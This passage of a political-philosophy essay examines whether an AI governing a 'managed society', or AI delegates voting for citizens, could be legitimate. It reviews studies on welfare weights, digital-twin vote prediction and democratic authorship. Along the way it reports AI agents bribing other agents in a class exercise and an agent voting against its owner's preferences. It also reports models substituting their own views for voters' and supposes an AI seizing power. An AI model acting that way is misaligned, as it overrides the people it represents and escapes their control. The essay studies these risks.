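The prioritarian result also depends on where zero is. A survey's bottom score may not represent a life with no happiness. If the true zero were 10 points lower, we would have to add 10 to every score before taking square roots, and Budget A would beat Budget B by 12.03 to 11.97. If we can compare people's scores but the scale has no natural zero, a theorem that Deschamps and Gevers proved in 1978 leaves two kinds of rule, under some further conditions, including that everyone counts equally. One maximises the total and the other gives absolute priority to the worst off, and in this example they still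 choose opposite budgets.

The number of people also matters. If housing and family policy could produce either one million people who rate their lives 8 or two million who rate them 5, the larger population has the higher total and the smaller one has the higher average. An AI setting those policies would need a rule for choosing between them.

### Stretching the scale

The table treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, but survey answers show only that "very happy" is happier than "pretty happy", not by how much.

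Suppose that in one town of 100 people, 10 say they are not too happy, 80 say pretty happy and 10 say very happy. In another town of 100, the numbers are 30, 35 and 35. If the answers score 1, 2 and 3 points, the second town is happier on average, by 2.05 to 2.00. But perhaps the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is twice as large as the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy". If the same answers score 0, 2 and 3 points instead, the first town is happier, by 1.90 to 1.75.

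In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) argue that nearly every ranking of average happiness has this problem. People who give the same answer may also differ in how happy they are, which makes the ranking even less certain. In their empirical appendix, Bond and Lang (2018) ranked 59 countries using answers from 2010 to 2014. Nigeria came first when they stretched the top of the scale, so that a few people were enormously happy, and last when they stretched the bottom by the same amount, so that a few people were extremely unhappy. These distortions were large enough to make happiness in the average country about as unequal as wealth in the United States.

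Much smaller stretches of the happiness scale can matter to a government choosing whether to fight unemployment or inflation. Assuming a conventional bell-shaped distribution of happiness, Bond and Lang found that an extra percentage point of unemployment in European countries did as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation. Modestly stretching the top of the scale lowered that figure to one point, and stretching the bottom by the same amount raised it to about 2.1. Bond and Lang point out that stretching the bottom amounts to giving more weight to the least happy people. An economist who thinks she is correcting a measurement might therefore be making the same choice as someone who picks Budget B over Budget A.

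Other researchers have replied that Bond and Lang exaggerate the danger. In *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, Kaiser and Vendrik (2020) find that relabelling the answers can reverse the estimated effect of, say, unemployment only if unemployment moves people up in one part of the scale and down in another. If it makes people less likely to reach any given level of happiness, no relabelling will make it look good for them.

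A larger study supports part of this reply. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found in experiments that people on average treat the steps of a scale as nearly equal. They then reanalysed wellbeing research from leading economics journals. If the steps can be any size, about 60% of the results could change direction. If the steps are only as unequal as the experiments made plausible, about 20% could. Most of the findings would then keep their direction, but 20% is not a negligible share.

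The sizes of effects are much less certain than their direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the estimated trade-off between unemployment and income could vary tenfold within the plausible range. An AI could be confident that losing a job makes people unhappy and still not know whether £20,000 or £200,000 a year would make up for it. A government dividing a budget between job protection and tax cuts needs at least a rough estimate of that amount.

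It could avoid the measurement problem by using the median score instead of the average, because stretching the scale never changes who is in the middle. But it would then overlook how the worst-off people are doing. Under Budget A the median is 9, and it would still be 9 if everyone in the third group fell from 1 to 0.

### Someone has to choose

Some of these problems may be temporary. Researchers have already used response times to estimate differences among people who give the same answer, and an AI might find far better methods. In *Rule by AI*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) put the question to Anthropic's model Claude, which replied that more intelligence "improves the map, not the destination". A chatbot's opinion is poor evidence of what a much more capable system could measure. But even a perfect measure would only confirm the scores in the table of budgets, and somebody would still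 have to decide how much the third group's misery counts against the comfort of the other two.

The engineers who build the AI might decide this without noticing. If they tell it to maximise average life satisfaction, they have chosen the rule that favours Budget A. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that every objective gives some values priority over others, and so settles disagreements that a democracy deliberately leaves open.

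Nobody can therefore fully specify good outcomes before asking which system of government produces them, because part of the specification is a political choice. The instrumentalist argument for AI rule includes the premise that the AI produces better results than any alternative, and that premise is incomplete until someone has made this choice.

A king or a company could also choose the weights, so this conclusion doesn't show that the choice must be democratic. It also doesn't show that people must choose often. They might vote on the weights once and leave everything else to the AI, although new questions would keep arising, such as how much to spend on a drug that adds ten years to old people's lives. Some options are bad on any reasonable weighting. A budget that gave the three groups 8, 5 and 1 would be worse than Budget B for two groups and no better for the other, so the AI could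 reject it without asking anyone about their values.

### Whether the AI could find the right weights

An instrumentalist can reply that weights, like drug doses, may be correct or incorrect. If a capable enough AI could discover the correct weights, voting on them would make no more sense than voting on the dose of a drug.

This assumes that moral questions have correct answers, which philosophers dispute. If there are no correct answers, the AI has nothing to discover, and its weights will just reflect whatever its makers preferred or its training happened to produce. Even if there are moral truths, they might not be precise enough to determine one budget. Perhaps it is wrong to leave a third of the population at 1, but Budgets B and C are both acceptable. Someone would then still have to choose between B and C, and the AI's moral knowledge would give it no special claim to make that choice.

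The objection is strongest if there is exactly one correct set of weights and the AI has found it. The inhabitants would have trouble confirming this, because even a long record of accurate forecasts wouldn't show that the AI's values were right. The AI could try to persuade them by argument, as moral reformers do. If it succeeded, they could adopt its weights themselves, and the AI would only need to advise them.

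Voters might define "efficient" and "happy" badly. They have often given the wrong weight to other people's interests, and for much of American history they gave almost none to the interests of slaves. An AI that insisted on giving slaves' interests equal weight would have been a much better judge than the electorate. A defender of democracy can answer that the country wasn't democratic enough, because slaves couldn't vote. But an electorate that includes everyone can still neglect a minority, and people can die as a result.

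Trivedi and colleagues argue that a decision can be technically correct and still lack legitimacy if the people it affects had no recognised way to challenge it. Part of their reason is practical, since people resist arrangements they consider illegitimate. That reason has little force in the managed society, where nobody is resisting. This leaves Estlund's moral claim that being right doesn't entitle anyone to rule. The need to choose weights does not prove that claim, and an instrumentalist who is confident the AI has the correct weights can still reject it.

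An instrumentalist without that confidence could instead have the AI base its weights on a prediction of what the inhabitants would choose.

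## AI that predicts what people would choose

If an AI could predict which weights people would choose, its makers would not have to choose for them. If it predicted that most inhabitants of the managed society would pick Budget B, it could adopt that budget, and the values behind it would come from the inhabitants. It could also predict how every adult would vote on every bill, so that policy followed public opinion without anyone having to read legislation. But the inhabitants still wouldn't have agreed to anything. The AI would be using *predicted consent*, a forecast that people would agree, in place of their agreement.

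### How an AI delegate would work

Most proposals give each citizen a separate AI. The physicist César Hidalgo introduced the idea in 2018 as *augmented democracy*. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. The AI collects evidence about you. You might fill in a questionnaire, sit through an interview, or let it see what you read and buy.
2. Engineers fit a model to this evidence, or give the evidence to a language model as background. The result is a *digital twin*, a program meant to answer as you would.
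3. When a bill comes up, the twin predicts whether you would vote for it.
4. A central system adds up everyone's predicted votes.
5. Until the count closes, you can replace your twin's vote with your own.

The main attraction of AI that predicts people's choices is that they would no longer have to choose between bundles of policies. In Brazil's 2022 presidential election, only Lula promised more subsidised pharmacies. A voter who wanted those and also a policy that only Bolsonaro promised had to pick one candidate's whole programme. An AI twin that predicted her choices could vote for both policies.

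In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) sees such delegates as a way back to direct democracy. Each owner would decide how much freedom to give the delegate and when to step in. *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023) described a phone that continually votes in its owner's name, and raised the problem of privacy, since a delegate has to know the opinions that a secret ballot hides. Part of Lavi's answer is that many people now share their politics online. But someone who posts about football and not about abortion has kept her views on abortion private, and a leak from her delegate would expose them.

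Scott Alexander calls his version the "Parliament of Angels". You might train your AI delegate by writing essays, or by naming a favourite pundit and listing your disagreements with them. It would then spend thousands of hours negotiating with everyone else's delegates, and vote as you would if you were smarter and better informed. You could still override it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, a small public version of the negotiating stage. It is a platform on which AI representatives deliberate for people.

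### Your vote or a wiser one

Designers have to decide what a delegate should copy. It could pick the party closest to a person's views on the issues, but people don't always vote that way. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gave Google's model Gemini the issue preferences of people in a survey on Germany's 2025 election. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of them, though only 15% reported voting for it. A conventional method, based on experts' judgements of where the parties stand, recommended it to 20%. Some respondents may have concealed an AfD vote. Others may agree with the party about immigration but not want it in government, and a delegate that considered only issues would vote for it anyway.

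Alexander's delegate would depart further from its owner's actual vote, because it would vote as a better-informed person would. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had gone further still with *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, had thought longer and were more like the people they wish they were. Their wishes are "extrapolated" because the AI works out how they would develop, and "coherent" because it acts only where different people's wishes converge. If most people oppose a vaccine because of a false rumour, such an AI might approve it anyway.

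Nobody can check this kind of forecast against a real vote, because the wiser voter doesn't exist. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tried a modest version on 100 fictional American voters. Language models predicted how each voter would vote. The models then scored each option's short-term and long-term consequences for that voter, and voted for the option with the higher weighted total. Suppose a fuel tax scores 40 in the short term and 70 in the long term for a commuter, while having no tax scores 60 and 50. The model votes for the tax only if the long term gets more than half the weight.

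When the models simply predicted votes, support for more immigration averaged 59%. When they gave most weight to long-term interests, it rose to 92%, in line with the models' own default view. Support for limiting carbon emissions also rose, from 75% to nearly 100%, but that shift was towards what most experts believe. An AI that votes according to someone's long-term interests may correct that person's mistakes or replace their opinions with its own, and on a question like immigration it is hard to tell which it has done. The votes of Republican and low-income profiles changed the most.

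### How accurate the predictions are

Predictions of how people actually vote are easier to test. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo used data from 267 Brazilian volunteers who had chosen between pairs of policies from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. They trained six language models on data from half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were usually more accurate than assuming that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which reprints the study, reports that all six models were less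 accurate for conservatives, centrists and people without a degree.

Those models are now old. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model to predict how 5,141 Americans voted in 2020. Both were right about 85% of the time. But the only options were Biden and Trump, and the models were given each voter's ideology, so a much simpler rule might also have done well.

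Both models underestimated the Democratic vote among men and among people with no more than a high-school education. Claude's estimates were nearly 11 points too low for each group, and it predicted a gap between men and women about three times as wide as the actual gap. Both models overestimated the Democratic vote among Native Americans by about 14 points, although the sample included only 89 of them.

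Repeating the question did not help, because Claude gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters, including those it got wrong. Telling Claude not to under-represent the voter's racial community roughly doubled its error for Native Americans. Leaving gender out of the profiles reduced the errors for men and women, but when the researchers left out race, Claude put the Democratic vote among Black people 18.5 points too low.

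A delegate with more information about its owner might rely less on stereotypes. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), these agents matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people did when they answered again two weeks later. Agents given only demographic facts reached about 70%.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller benefit. The researchers built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and tested them on 164 new outcomes, in politics and many other areas. Their accuracy score measures how close a twin's answer is to the answer of the person it models. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin scores 0.833 if it answers 6 and the person answers 5. The correlation measures how well the twins predict which people will give higher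 answers than others, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (language model) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The correlation matters more for a delegate, because a model can come close to most people's answers by giving everyone a typical one. Peng and colleagues also point out that Park's data are not public, so outsiders can't easily check how far the interviews had already covered the survey questions.

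Two smaller tests are no more encouraging. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tested language models on a Taiwanese election survey. Without any training on the people surveyed, the best model predicted 52.1% of answers correctly. Always guessing the most common answer got 46.6% right, and an ordinary statistical model trained on about 960 of the respondents got 58.3%. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which thirty students trained personal agents by talking to them. The agents matched their owners' votes on ten shareholder proposals 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two agents matched all ten votes, after their owners had made them ask harder questions or argue back. When the agents later negotiated with one another, many bribed agents that already agreed with them.

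### When individual errors cancel out

A system of delegates can produce the right result even if it often gets individuals wrong. Suppose 52% of voters support a bill, and the delegates correctly predict the votes of 85% of supporters and 85% of opponents. They cast 0.52 × 0.85 + 0.48 × 0.15, or 51.4%, of their votes in favour, and the bill passes. If they instead predict 80% of supporters and 90% of opponents correctly, their overall accuracy is still about 85%, but only 46.4% of their votes are in favour, so the bill fails. Qi and colleagues found errors that lean one way within large groups, so high overall accuracy does not guarantee the right result.

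In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) gave language models short personal profiles of 3,880 Czechs and had the models predict each person's vote in the 2021 parliamentary election. The predicted totals came close to the official result, although the researchers did not expect the individual predictions to be reliable. The models' training data included material from after the election, so the predictions may partly reflect the published result.

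Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) found in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* that asking a model how a group's answers would be spread was cheaper and more accurate than simulating each member. If the only aim is to forecast what the public would decide, people may not need their own AI delegates.

### Asimov's single voter

Isaac Asimov imagined an extreme version of this idea in his 1955 story "Franchise". A computer called Multivac selects one American, a store clerk named Norman Muller, to represent the whole electorate. It asks him questions, including what he thinks of the price of eggs, and combines his answers with data it already has to work out who would have won every election in the country. Nobody asks Norman whom he would vote for. He is nervous beforehand, but afterwards he is proud that Americans have exercised their right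 to vote through him.

Suppose Multivac is never wrong. The country gets the president it would have elected, without the expense of a campaign. People's views still affect the outcome, because Multivac would have named the other candidate if opinion had shifted the other way. But they affect it roughly as shoppers affect the price of eggs, without anyone deciding to use that influence or being able to withhold it. If a lifelong supporter of one party would have voted against it this time, Multivac's prediction would account for that, but he would never get to cast the vote himself.

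### Why a forecast of consent isn't consent

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a similar problem in the 1970s. John Rawls had defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, he would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. You can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed to it on Monday.

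A supporter of AI delegates could say that this example depends on ignorance, and that a good delegate would predict an informed choice. But suppose your sister forges your signature on a mortgage because she knows you would sign after reading every page. Even if you are pleased when you find out, you haven't taken out the mortgage until you sign it yourself.

Dworkin accepted that hypothetical agreement can help show what is fair. If poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing, one might say that everyone would have agreed beforehand to abandon such a hand. Nobody did agree, but the remark helps show that abandoning it is fair. Similarly, a forecast that nearly everyone would accept Budget B is evidence that it is a good budget. But this is an argument about results. As Estlund's question about experts showed, being right about the budget may not entitle the AI to impose it.

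A vote reveals what the voter wants, but it also helps to give someone an office or a bill the force of law, which a forecast can't do. Similarly, everyone at a wedding may know that the bride will say yes, but she isn't married until she says it. Voting also makes the voter partly responsible for the result. She can't entirely disown a war she voted for, whereas she could say that she had nothing to do with it if her AI twin had cast the vote. Lavi worries that people who are only asked for opinions, with no responsibility for the consequences, will give careless ones.

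People sometimes form a view only when they have to decide. Students in the Stanford class found that they weren't sure what they thought on many issues. One agent correctly predicted that its owner cared most about transparency, though he had never put it that way. At other times, the students felt they were letting the AI think for them.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close a street to cars. A shopkeeper opposes the closure, then comes to support it after talking to a customer who uses a wheelchair. If she had talked to a delivery driver instead, she might not have changed her mind. A powerful enough AI could predict the conversation as well as the vote. But if nobody has to vote, she has less reason to have the conversation. The AI must then choose an imaginary one for her, and that choice could decide her vote. Coherent extrapolated volition has the same problem on a larger scale,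 because people who thought for longer might reach different conclusions depending on what they read first.

### When the delegate's vote could count as yours

The best reply is that democracies already rely on guesses about what voters want. Members of parliament vote on clauses that almost none of their constituents have heard of. They judge what constituents want from letters, polls and conversations, which are much cruder evidence than a long interview with every voter. Some don't try to vote as their constituents would. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative who gave up his own judgement for their opinion would be betraying them. If parliaments are still legitimate, then an AI delegate that predicts voters' choices more accurately, and that each voter can override, should be too.

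Another argument for the same conclusion comes from medicine. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient because the patient would want it. Predicted consent is good enough there because the surgeon can't ask him. By the same reasoning, it would be good enough for legislation, since nobody can ask millions of people about every clause of every bill.

But the surgeon has to ask once the patient wakes up, and members of parliament make their guesses after people have voted them into office. The reply therefore works when a citizen has chosen her delegate, knows roughly how it decides, and can dismiss it. She has then consented to the arrangement, and the delegate predicts only her view of particular bills, much as a lawyer settles details for a client. The reply doesn't work for Multivac, or for a managed society whose AI predicts everyone's choices though nobody appointed it.

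The override also has to be usable. Suppose a legislature holds 1,000 votes a year and a delegate gets 85% of them right. Its owner would want to reverse 150, but she would have to check all 1,000 to find them. At ten minutes each, that would take about 167 hours, or four working weeks. The delegate could instead alert her when its confidence was low. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) cites research in which models given people's earlier votes were well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. If that holds for legislation, she could review only a few dozen bills. But Claude's consistent mistakes about American voters suggest that a delegate can be wrong without indicating any uncertainty.

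Someone represented by an AI delegate would also need to know that it was still acting on her preferences. *Building Political Superintelligence* reports that small changes in the wording of a shareholder proposal could easily flip an AI's voting recommendation, and points out that the company behind a model can alter an agent's behaviour at any time. In the Stanford exercise, students could not override their agents during the negotiations, and one student's agent voted against all her preferences without giving a clear reason.

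Even with a reliable delegate, most people would probably not override its votes very often. Their silence would count as a vote, and an outsider could not tell whether they agreed, were busy or had forgotten that they had a delegate. The system could instead require each person to confirm a vote before it counted. People would then cast their own votes and the delegate would only advise them, but hardly anyone would vote on most bills. A legislature could keep automatic votes for routine matters and require confirmation for wars, constitutional changes and the rules governing delegates, provided that people, not delegates, decided which matters were routine.

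## What it takes to be an author of the laws one lives under

A citizen who confirms her delegate's vote has cast that vote herself, but it is less obvious that she has helped to write the law. Millions of other people voted too, and the result would almost certainly have been the same without her. Defenders of democracy often claim that voters are authors of their own laws. If so, the inhabitants of the managed society lack something important even if they like all their laws, but they may lack much less if the claim is exaggerated.

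### Obeying only yourself

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that people could live under a common power and remain as free as before if they made the laws themselves. Someone who resolves to stop drinking and then turns down a glass of wine is constrained, but not by anyone else. Rousseau thought the same could be true of a whole people if the laws came from all the citizens and applied to all of them. He did not think electing representatives was enough. He wrote that the English were free only while they were electing members of Parliament, and were slaves the rest of the time.

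The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave this idea its best-known modern form in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). He argued that people subject to the law must be able to understand themselves as its authors. Modern law lets people obey for any reason, including fear of a fine, but Habermas thinks the law is more than organised force only if people could also obey it because they accept the reasons for it. In a society without a shared religion, he thinks those reasons have to come from citizens arguing with one another. He also thinks private liberty and political participation depend on each other. Citizens must be able to speak and meet freely to make laws together, and they can settle which liberties they should have only through that shared lawmaking. Inhabitants of the managed society are free to publish what they like only because the AI decided to allow it.

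For Habermas, citizens author their laws through a public argument that starts in homes and newspapers and ends in parliament, so nobody needs to have cast a deciding vote. He holds that a law is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. An AI could try to calculate which laws meet this test, but it would again be relying on predicted consent, and Habermas wants people to hold the discussion themselves.

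In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Anna Stilz (2015) draws a similar distinction between citizens as "takers", who benefit from institutions, and as "makers", who create them. She uses it to explain what was wrong with colonial rule. She writes that it is debatable whether an independent India in the 1890s would have protected human rights better than Britain did, but she denies that protecting human rights is enough to justify ruling another people. The inhabitants of the managed society do very well as takers, but democrats still have to show that a citizen of a large country is ever much of a maker.

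### One vote in a million

Suppose a million other people vote on a law, and each is equally likely to vote either way. Your vote decides the result only if they split exactly 500,000 to 500,000. With N other voters, the chance of that is about

√(2 / πN),

which for a million voters is 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. If each of them instead has a 51% chance of voting yes, you have to multiply this by (4 × 0.51 × 0.49)^(N/2). The number in brackets is 0.9996, but raised to the power of 500,000 it reduces your chance to about 1 in 10⁹⁰. There are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

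The second figure is too pessimistic, because nobody knows an electorate's leaning so exactly. If you know only that it lies between 45% and 55%, with every value equally likely, your chance of casting the deciding vote is about 1 in 100,000. Even so, someone who voted every year for sixty years would almost certainly never decide an election. In an evenly divided club with 100 other members, the chance is 8%. A vote is more likely to be decisive in a small group, which may help explain why Rousseau admired small city-states.

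Losing voters have a more direct complaint. If a law passes by 52% to 48% among a million voters, 480,000 people have to live under a law they voted against. Rousseau replied that citizens vote on what the common good requires, not on what they want for themselves. On his view, someone who loses was mistaken about the common good, and she would not have done what she really willed if her side had won.

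That reply might satisfy a voter who shares the majority's aims and disagrees about the means, but not a woman whose village the majority has voted to flood for a reservoir, since she may not have been mistaken about anything. It is also dangerous for a democrat to use. If losing a vote matters only because it shows that you were wrong about the common good, an AI that identifies the common good more reliably than the majority could tell you the same thing with more authority.

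### Kolodny's case against authorship

In "Rule Over None I" (2014), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that an interest in running your own life does not justify democracy. He distinguishes a decision's *correspondence* with your judgement, meaning that it is the one you favour, from your influence over it. Influence is *decisive* when the result depends on your choice, and *contributory* when your choice is one of many factors in the result, whether or not the result would have changed without it.

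None of these seems to make voters into authors. A king who happened to agree with you would give you as much correspondence as an election you won, and more than an election you lost. You have something like decisive influence over your choice of career, but citizens can't all have it over the same law. Every voter has contributory influence, but in a large country it is so small that it's hard to see how it could make anyone's life more their own. Jason Brennan makes much the same objection in *Against Democracy*.

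Stilz (2024), in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, partly agrees with the sceptics. She imagines a large group of friends at a restaurant who take a majority vote on what you will eat. You would be more autonomous if you ordered for yourself, and a vote in the group's decision hardly makes up for losing that choice.

Kolodny defends democracy because it prevents some people from ranking above others. If he is right that authorship adds nothing, the inhabitants of the managed society have lost only a tiny influence over each law, and in return they get more laws that they agree with.

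### Writing the laws together

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, their reply to the sceptics, Lovett and Zuehl (2022) accept that no voter controls the law. But they think people can also be authors of something together, and that the sceptics are wrong to look for the kind of authorship a person has over her own career.

Lovett and Zuehl begin with a case very close to the managed society. A reliable deity creates an algorithm that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. They think that people in an unjust society would have strong reasons to replace their legislature with it, but conclude that doing so would lose them authorship of their political life. The loss can't be equality of power, because everyone is equally powerless under the algorithm. They don't think it is freedom from coercion either, because they doubt that an algorithm can coerce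 anyone.

An instrumentalist can deny there is any loss to explain. Lovett and Zuehl admit that some philosophers find the example too fantastic to judge, so they compare it to a more familiar complaint, that a rigid constitution subjects people to the decisions of the dead. Dead people have no power over anyone, but many of us still object to living under rules we can't change. The comparison helps but isn't decisive, since people may object to old constitutions mainly because they are out of date, which the algorithm would never be.

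To explain how millions of people could be authors together, Lovett and Zuehl adapt an account of joint intention by the philosopher Michael Bratman. People jointly intend to do something when:

1. each of them aims at their doing it together;
2. each has a plan to contribute, and the plans are compatible;
3. most of them would carry out their part only if they thought enough others would carry out theirs.

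Suppose two people who share a house agree to paint it blue. One paints the front and back, the other paints the sides, and neither would bother without the other. They are joint authors of the colour because it expresses an intention they share. Similarly, suppose Democratic voters in 1932 aim to create Social Security together and plan to vote for Franklin Roosevelt, provided enough others might do so. If their shared intention led to the law of 1935, they were among its authors.

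This gives Lovett and Zuehl an answer to the calculation about tied votes. You can help to cause something without deciding whether it happens, as each atom in a thrown brick helps to break a window. They also deny that your share of the authorship shrinks as the electorate grows. In their view, your authorship depends on how much influence the shared intention has, and an intention that millions of people share can have a great deal, so you need only some influence of your own.

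That seems partly right. A singer in a choir of a thousand can be proud of the performance, although nobody would have noticed if she had stopped. But she would probably claim less of the credit than a member of a quartet would, and it's hard to explain why on this account. Lovett and Zuehl do explain why a country shouldn't vote on whom you marry. You would often lose, and even if you won, you would have got the spouse you wanted only because enough other people agreed.

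People who lose ordinary votes have less self-government. A voter who opposed a law is not one of its authors, and people who are always in the minority have relatively little self-government. Most losers still have some, because they may have won earlier elections whose laws are still in force, and they often agree with the winners about the general character of a policy. British voters who disagree about whether the National Health Service should get £190 billion or £200 billion may all want it to exist, and can jointly be authors of its existence.

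Lovett and Zuehl regard these limits as plausible consequences of their view, but the limits weaken the case against AI rule for some people. A religious minority that has lost every vote on schools and marriage for fifty years has little authorship to give up. If the AI treated the minority better than the majority does, its members would have good reason to prefer the AI, unless they cared a great deal about the few things they had agreed on with everyone else.

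It is also unclear how many voters have the intentions that the account requires. Someone who voted for Roosevelt because he promised to end Prohibition was not trying to create Social Security. Other people vote from habit or duty, and would do so whatever others did. Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, had already argued that if voters are as ignorant, irrational and easily led as many political scientists believe, they get little of this good from democracy. Replacing their legislature with an AI might then take away something that few of them had. Lovett and Zuehl could answer that we may owe people the chance to govern themselves even if they are unlikely to use it well, just as parents should let their adult children make their own decisions.

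### Sharing a political will

Stilz has developed the idea, in work including *The Value of Self-Determination* (2014), that people govern themselves when their institutions reflect a will they share. *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, an interview with her, explains that people share a political will when they are committed to a common political enterprise and to certain values and procedures for running it. They don't have to agree about particular laws, so Stilz doesn't require a citizen to be on the winning side.

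In her own university department, for example, she often disagrees with her colleagues about whom to hire, but she accepts their decisions because she wants the department to make them together. If the dean overruled her colleagues, she would think he had disrespected her, even if he appointed the candidate she preferred. By the same reasoning, a citizen who loses a vote on a new tax can still see the result as partly hers, because she endorses the procedure and the community that produced it. The woman in the flooded village might see it that way too, though it would be understandable if she didn't.

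Besides voting, citizens pay taxes, obey laws and cooperate with judges and police, mostly without anyone forcing them. Stilz argues that they maintain the state together by doing so. Because people also do these things under threat, she adds two conditions. The state must protect basic rights, so that it is reasonable for people to value their cooperation, and citizens must by and large affirm that cooperation.

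On this view, voting is not enough for self-government. Stilz imagines that the United States had annexed its zone of Germany after 1945, following a referendum in which every American and German had an equal vote. The Americans would have outnumbered the Germans, and she thinks the annexation would have been illegitimate.

Stilz doesn't think voting is necessary either. Suppose that after free discussion people agree that their monarch is especially wise, virtuous and good at interpreting their joint commitments. They leave everyday decisions to her, and she applies those commitments reasonably. Stilz holds that these people would be as self-determining as the citizens of a democracy, as long as they could withdraw their authorisation, for example through a procedure for amending the constitution. Stilz still thinks justice often demands equal votes, because they give people equal standing.

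A democrat should take this example seriously, because an AI could easily take the monarch's place in it. Stilz's account implies that the people in the managed society would be governing themselves if they had freely decided that an AI understood their shared commitments better than any parliament, and if they could reverse that decision.

The weakness of Stilz's account is that people can come to affirm almost any arrangement they grow up with. She gives the example of Hawaii, where American plantation owners overthrew the monarchy in 1893 and the United States annexed the islands five years later. By the 1950s more than 90% of voters supported statehood, and Stilz thinks their support superseded any reason to restore independence. An AI that took power without asking anyone might likewise win over the next generation by governing well. She requires people to form their commitments freely,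 but it would be hard to tell whether people who had never known another government had done so. People who still objected would also have a weak claim against the AI if giving them their own institutions were impractical.

Lovett and Zuehl would object that approving of something doesn't make you its author. They discuss a community whose elders make all the decisions but would lose their position without popular support. Its members are authors of being ruled by the elders, but they are not authors of the elders' decisions unless they also determine what those decisions are. People ruled by an AI they could dismiss would be in the same situation, having made one large choice instead of many smaller ones.

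### The client and the architect

People often call a house their own work even when an architect designed it. Suppose a client asks for three bedrooms and a workshop for at most £400,000. She sees from the drawings that a larger kitchen will mean a smaller garden, and she approves the design. Until the builders start, she can send it back or dismiss the architect. She has set the goals, understood the choice, endorsed the result and had the power to change it. A people that commissions an AI to govern could do some of these things without the others.

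Endorsing the result matters least to authorship. You can love a house you inherited, and a client who hates her new house still commissioned it. Most people in the managed society endorse the results, but Lovett and Zuehl point out that a life can match your aims without expressing them.

Setting the goals matters more. If the inhabitants voted to give extra weight to the worst-off, and the AI then adopted Budget B, the budget would reflect their choice. How much else they had chosen would depend on how specific they had been. Telling an AI to make a society efficient and happy is like telling an architect to build something nice. Most clients start with a vague brief and discover what they want by rejecting drawings. The inhabitants would need to reject the AI's proposals in the same way, because they could not foresee every conflict between their goals.

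Rousseau thought that a new people would need a lawgiver to draft its laws, ideally a superior intelligence that understood human passions without feeling them. But he insisted that only the people, not the lawgiver, had the right to enact them. On his view, an AI could write every law in the country as long as the citizens themselves adopted them.

To do that as authors, they would have to understand roughly what they were adopting. The client doesn't need to check the engineer's calculations, but she needs to know about the garden. Voters who approve a health budget need to know that it will close the hospital in a small town, even if they can't follow the model that predicts how many lives this will save. The philosopher Blain Neufeld (2019), in *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*, also bases authorship on shared intentions, but he ties it to the reasons citizens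 give one another for their laws. If he is right, each voter's private understanding of the budget would not be enough.

The ability to change the result matters even to people who never use it. Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that elects a right-wing party. If the Communists had won, a foreign power would have launched a coup and installed the right-wing party anyway. The voters get the government they chose, but they are less fully its authors because they could not have put anyone else in power. An AI that followed the voters' instructions only when it already agreed with them would weaken their authorship in the same way. And if people voted to hand over power for good, they would have chosen an arrangement that neither they nor their grandchildren could ever change.

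| | Set the ends | Understand the choice | Endorse the result | Can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An architect's client | Yes | The main trade-offs | Usually | Yes |
| Voters in a democracy | Broadly, through parties | Often poorly | Winners more than losers | Yes, at elections |
| People who vote once to install an AI for good | Once | Perhaps, at the time | Probably | No |
| People who can revise an AI's instructions | Yes | If they see the main trade-offs | Probably | Yes |
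| Inhabitants of the managed society | No | No | Mostly | Not by right |

Existing democracies don't do very well in this table, and people who could revise an AI's instructions might do better. In some countries they would certainly have more say over society's goals than they now get from choosing between two parties every few years.

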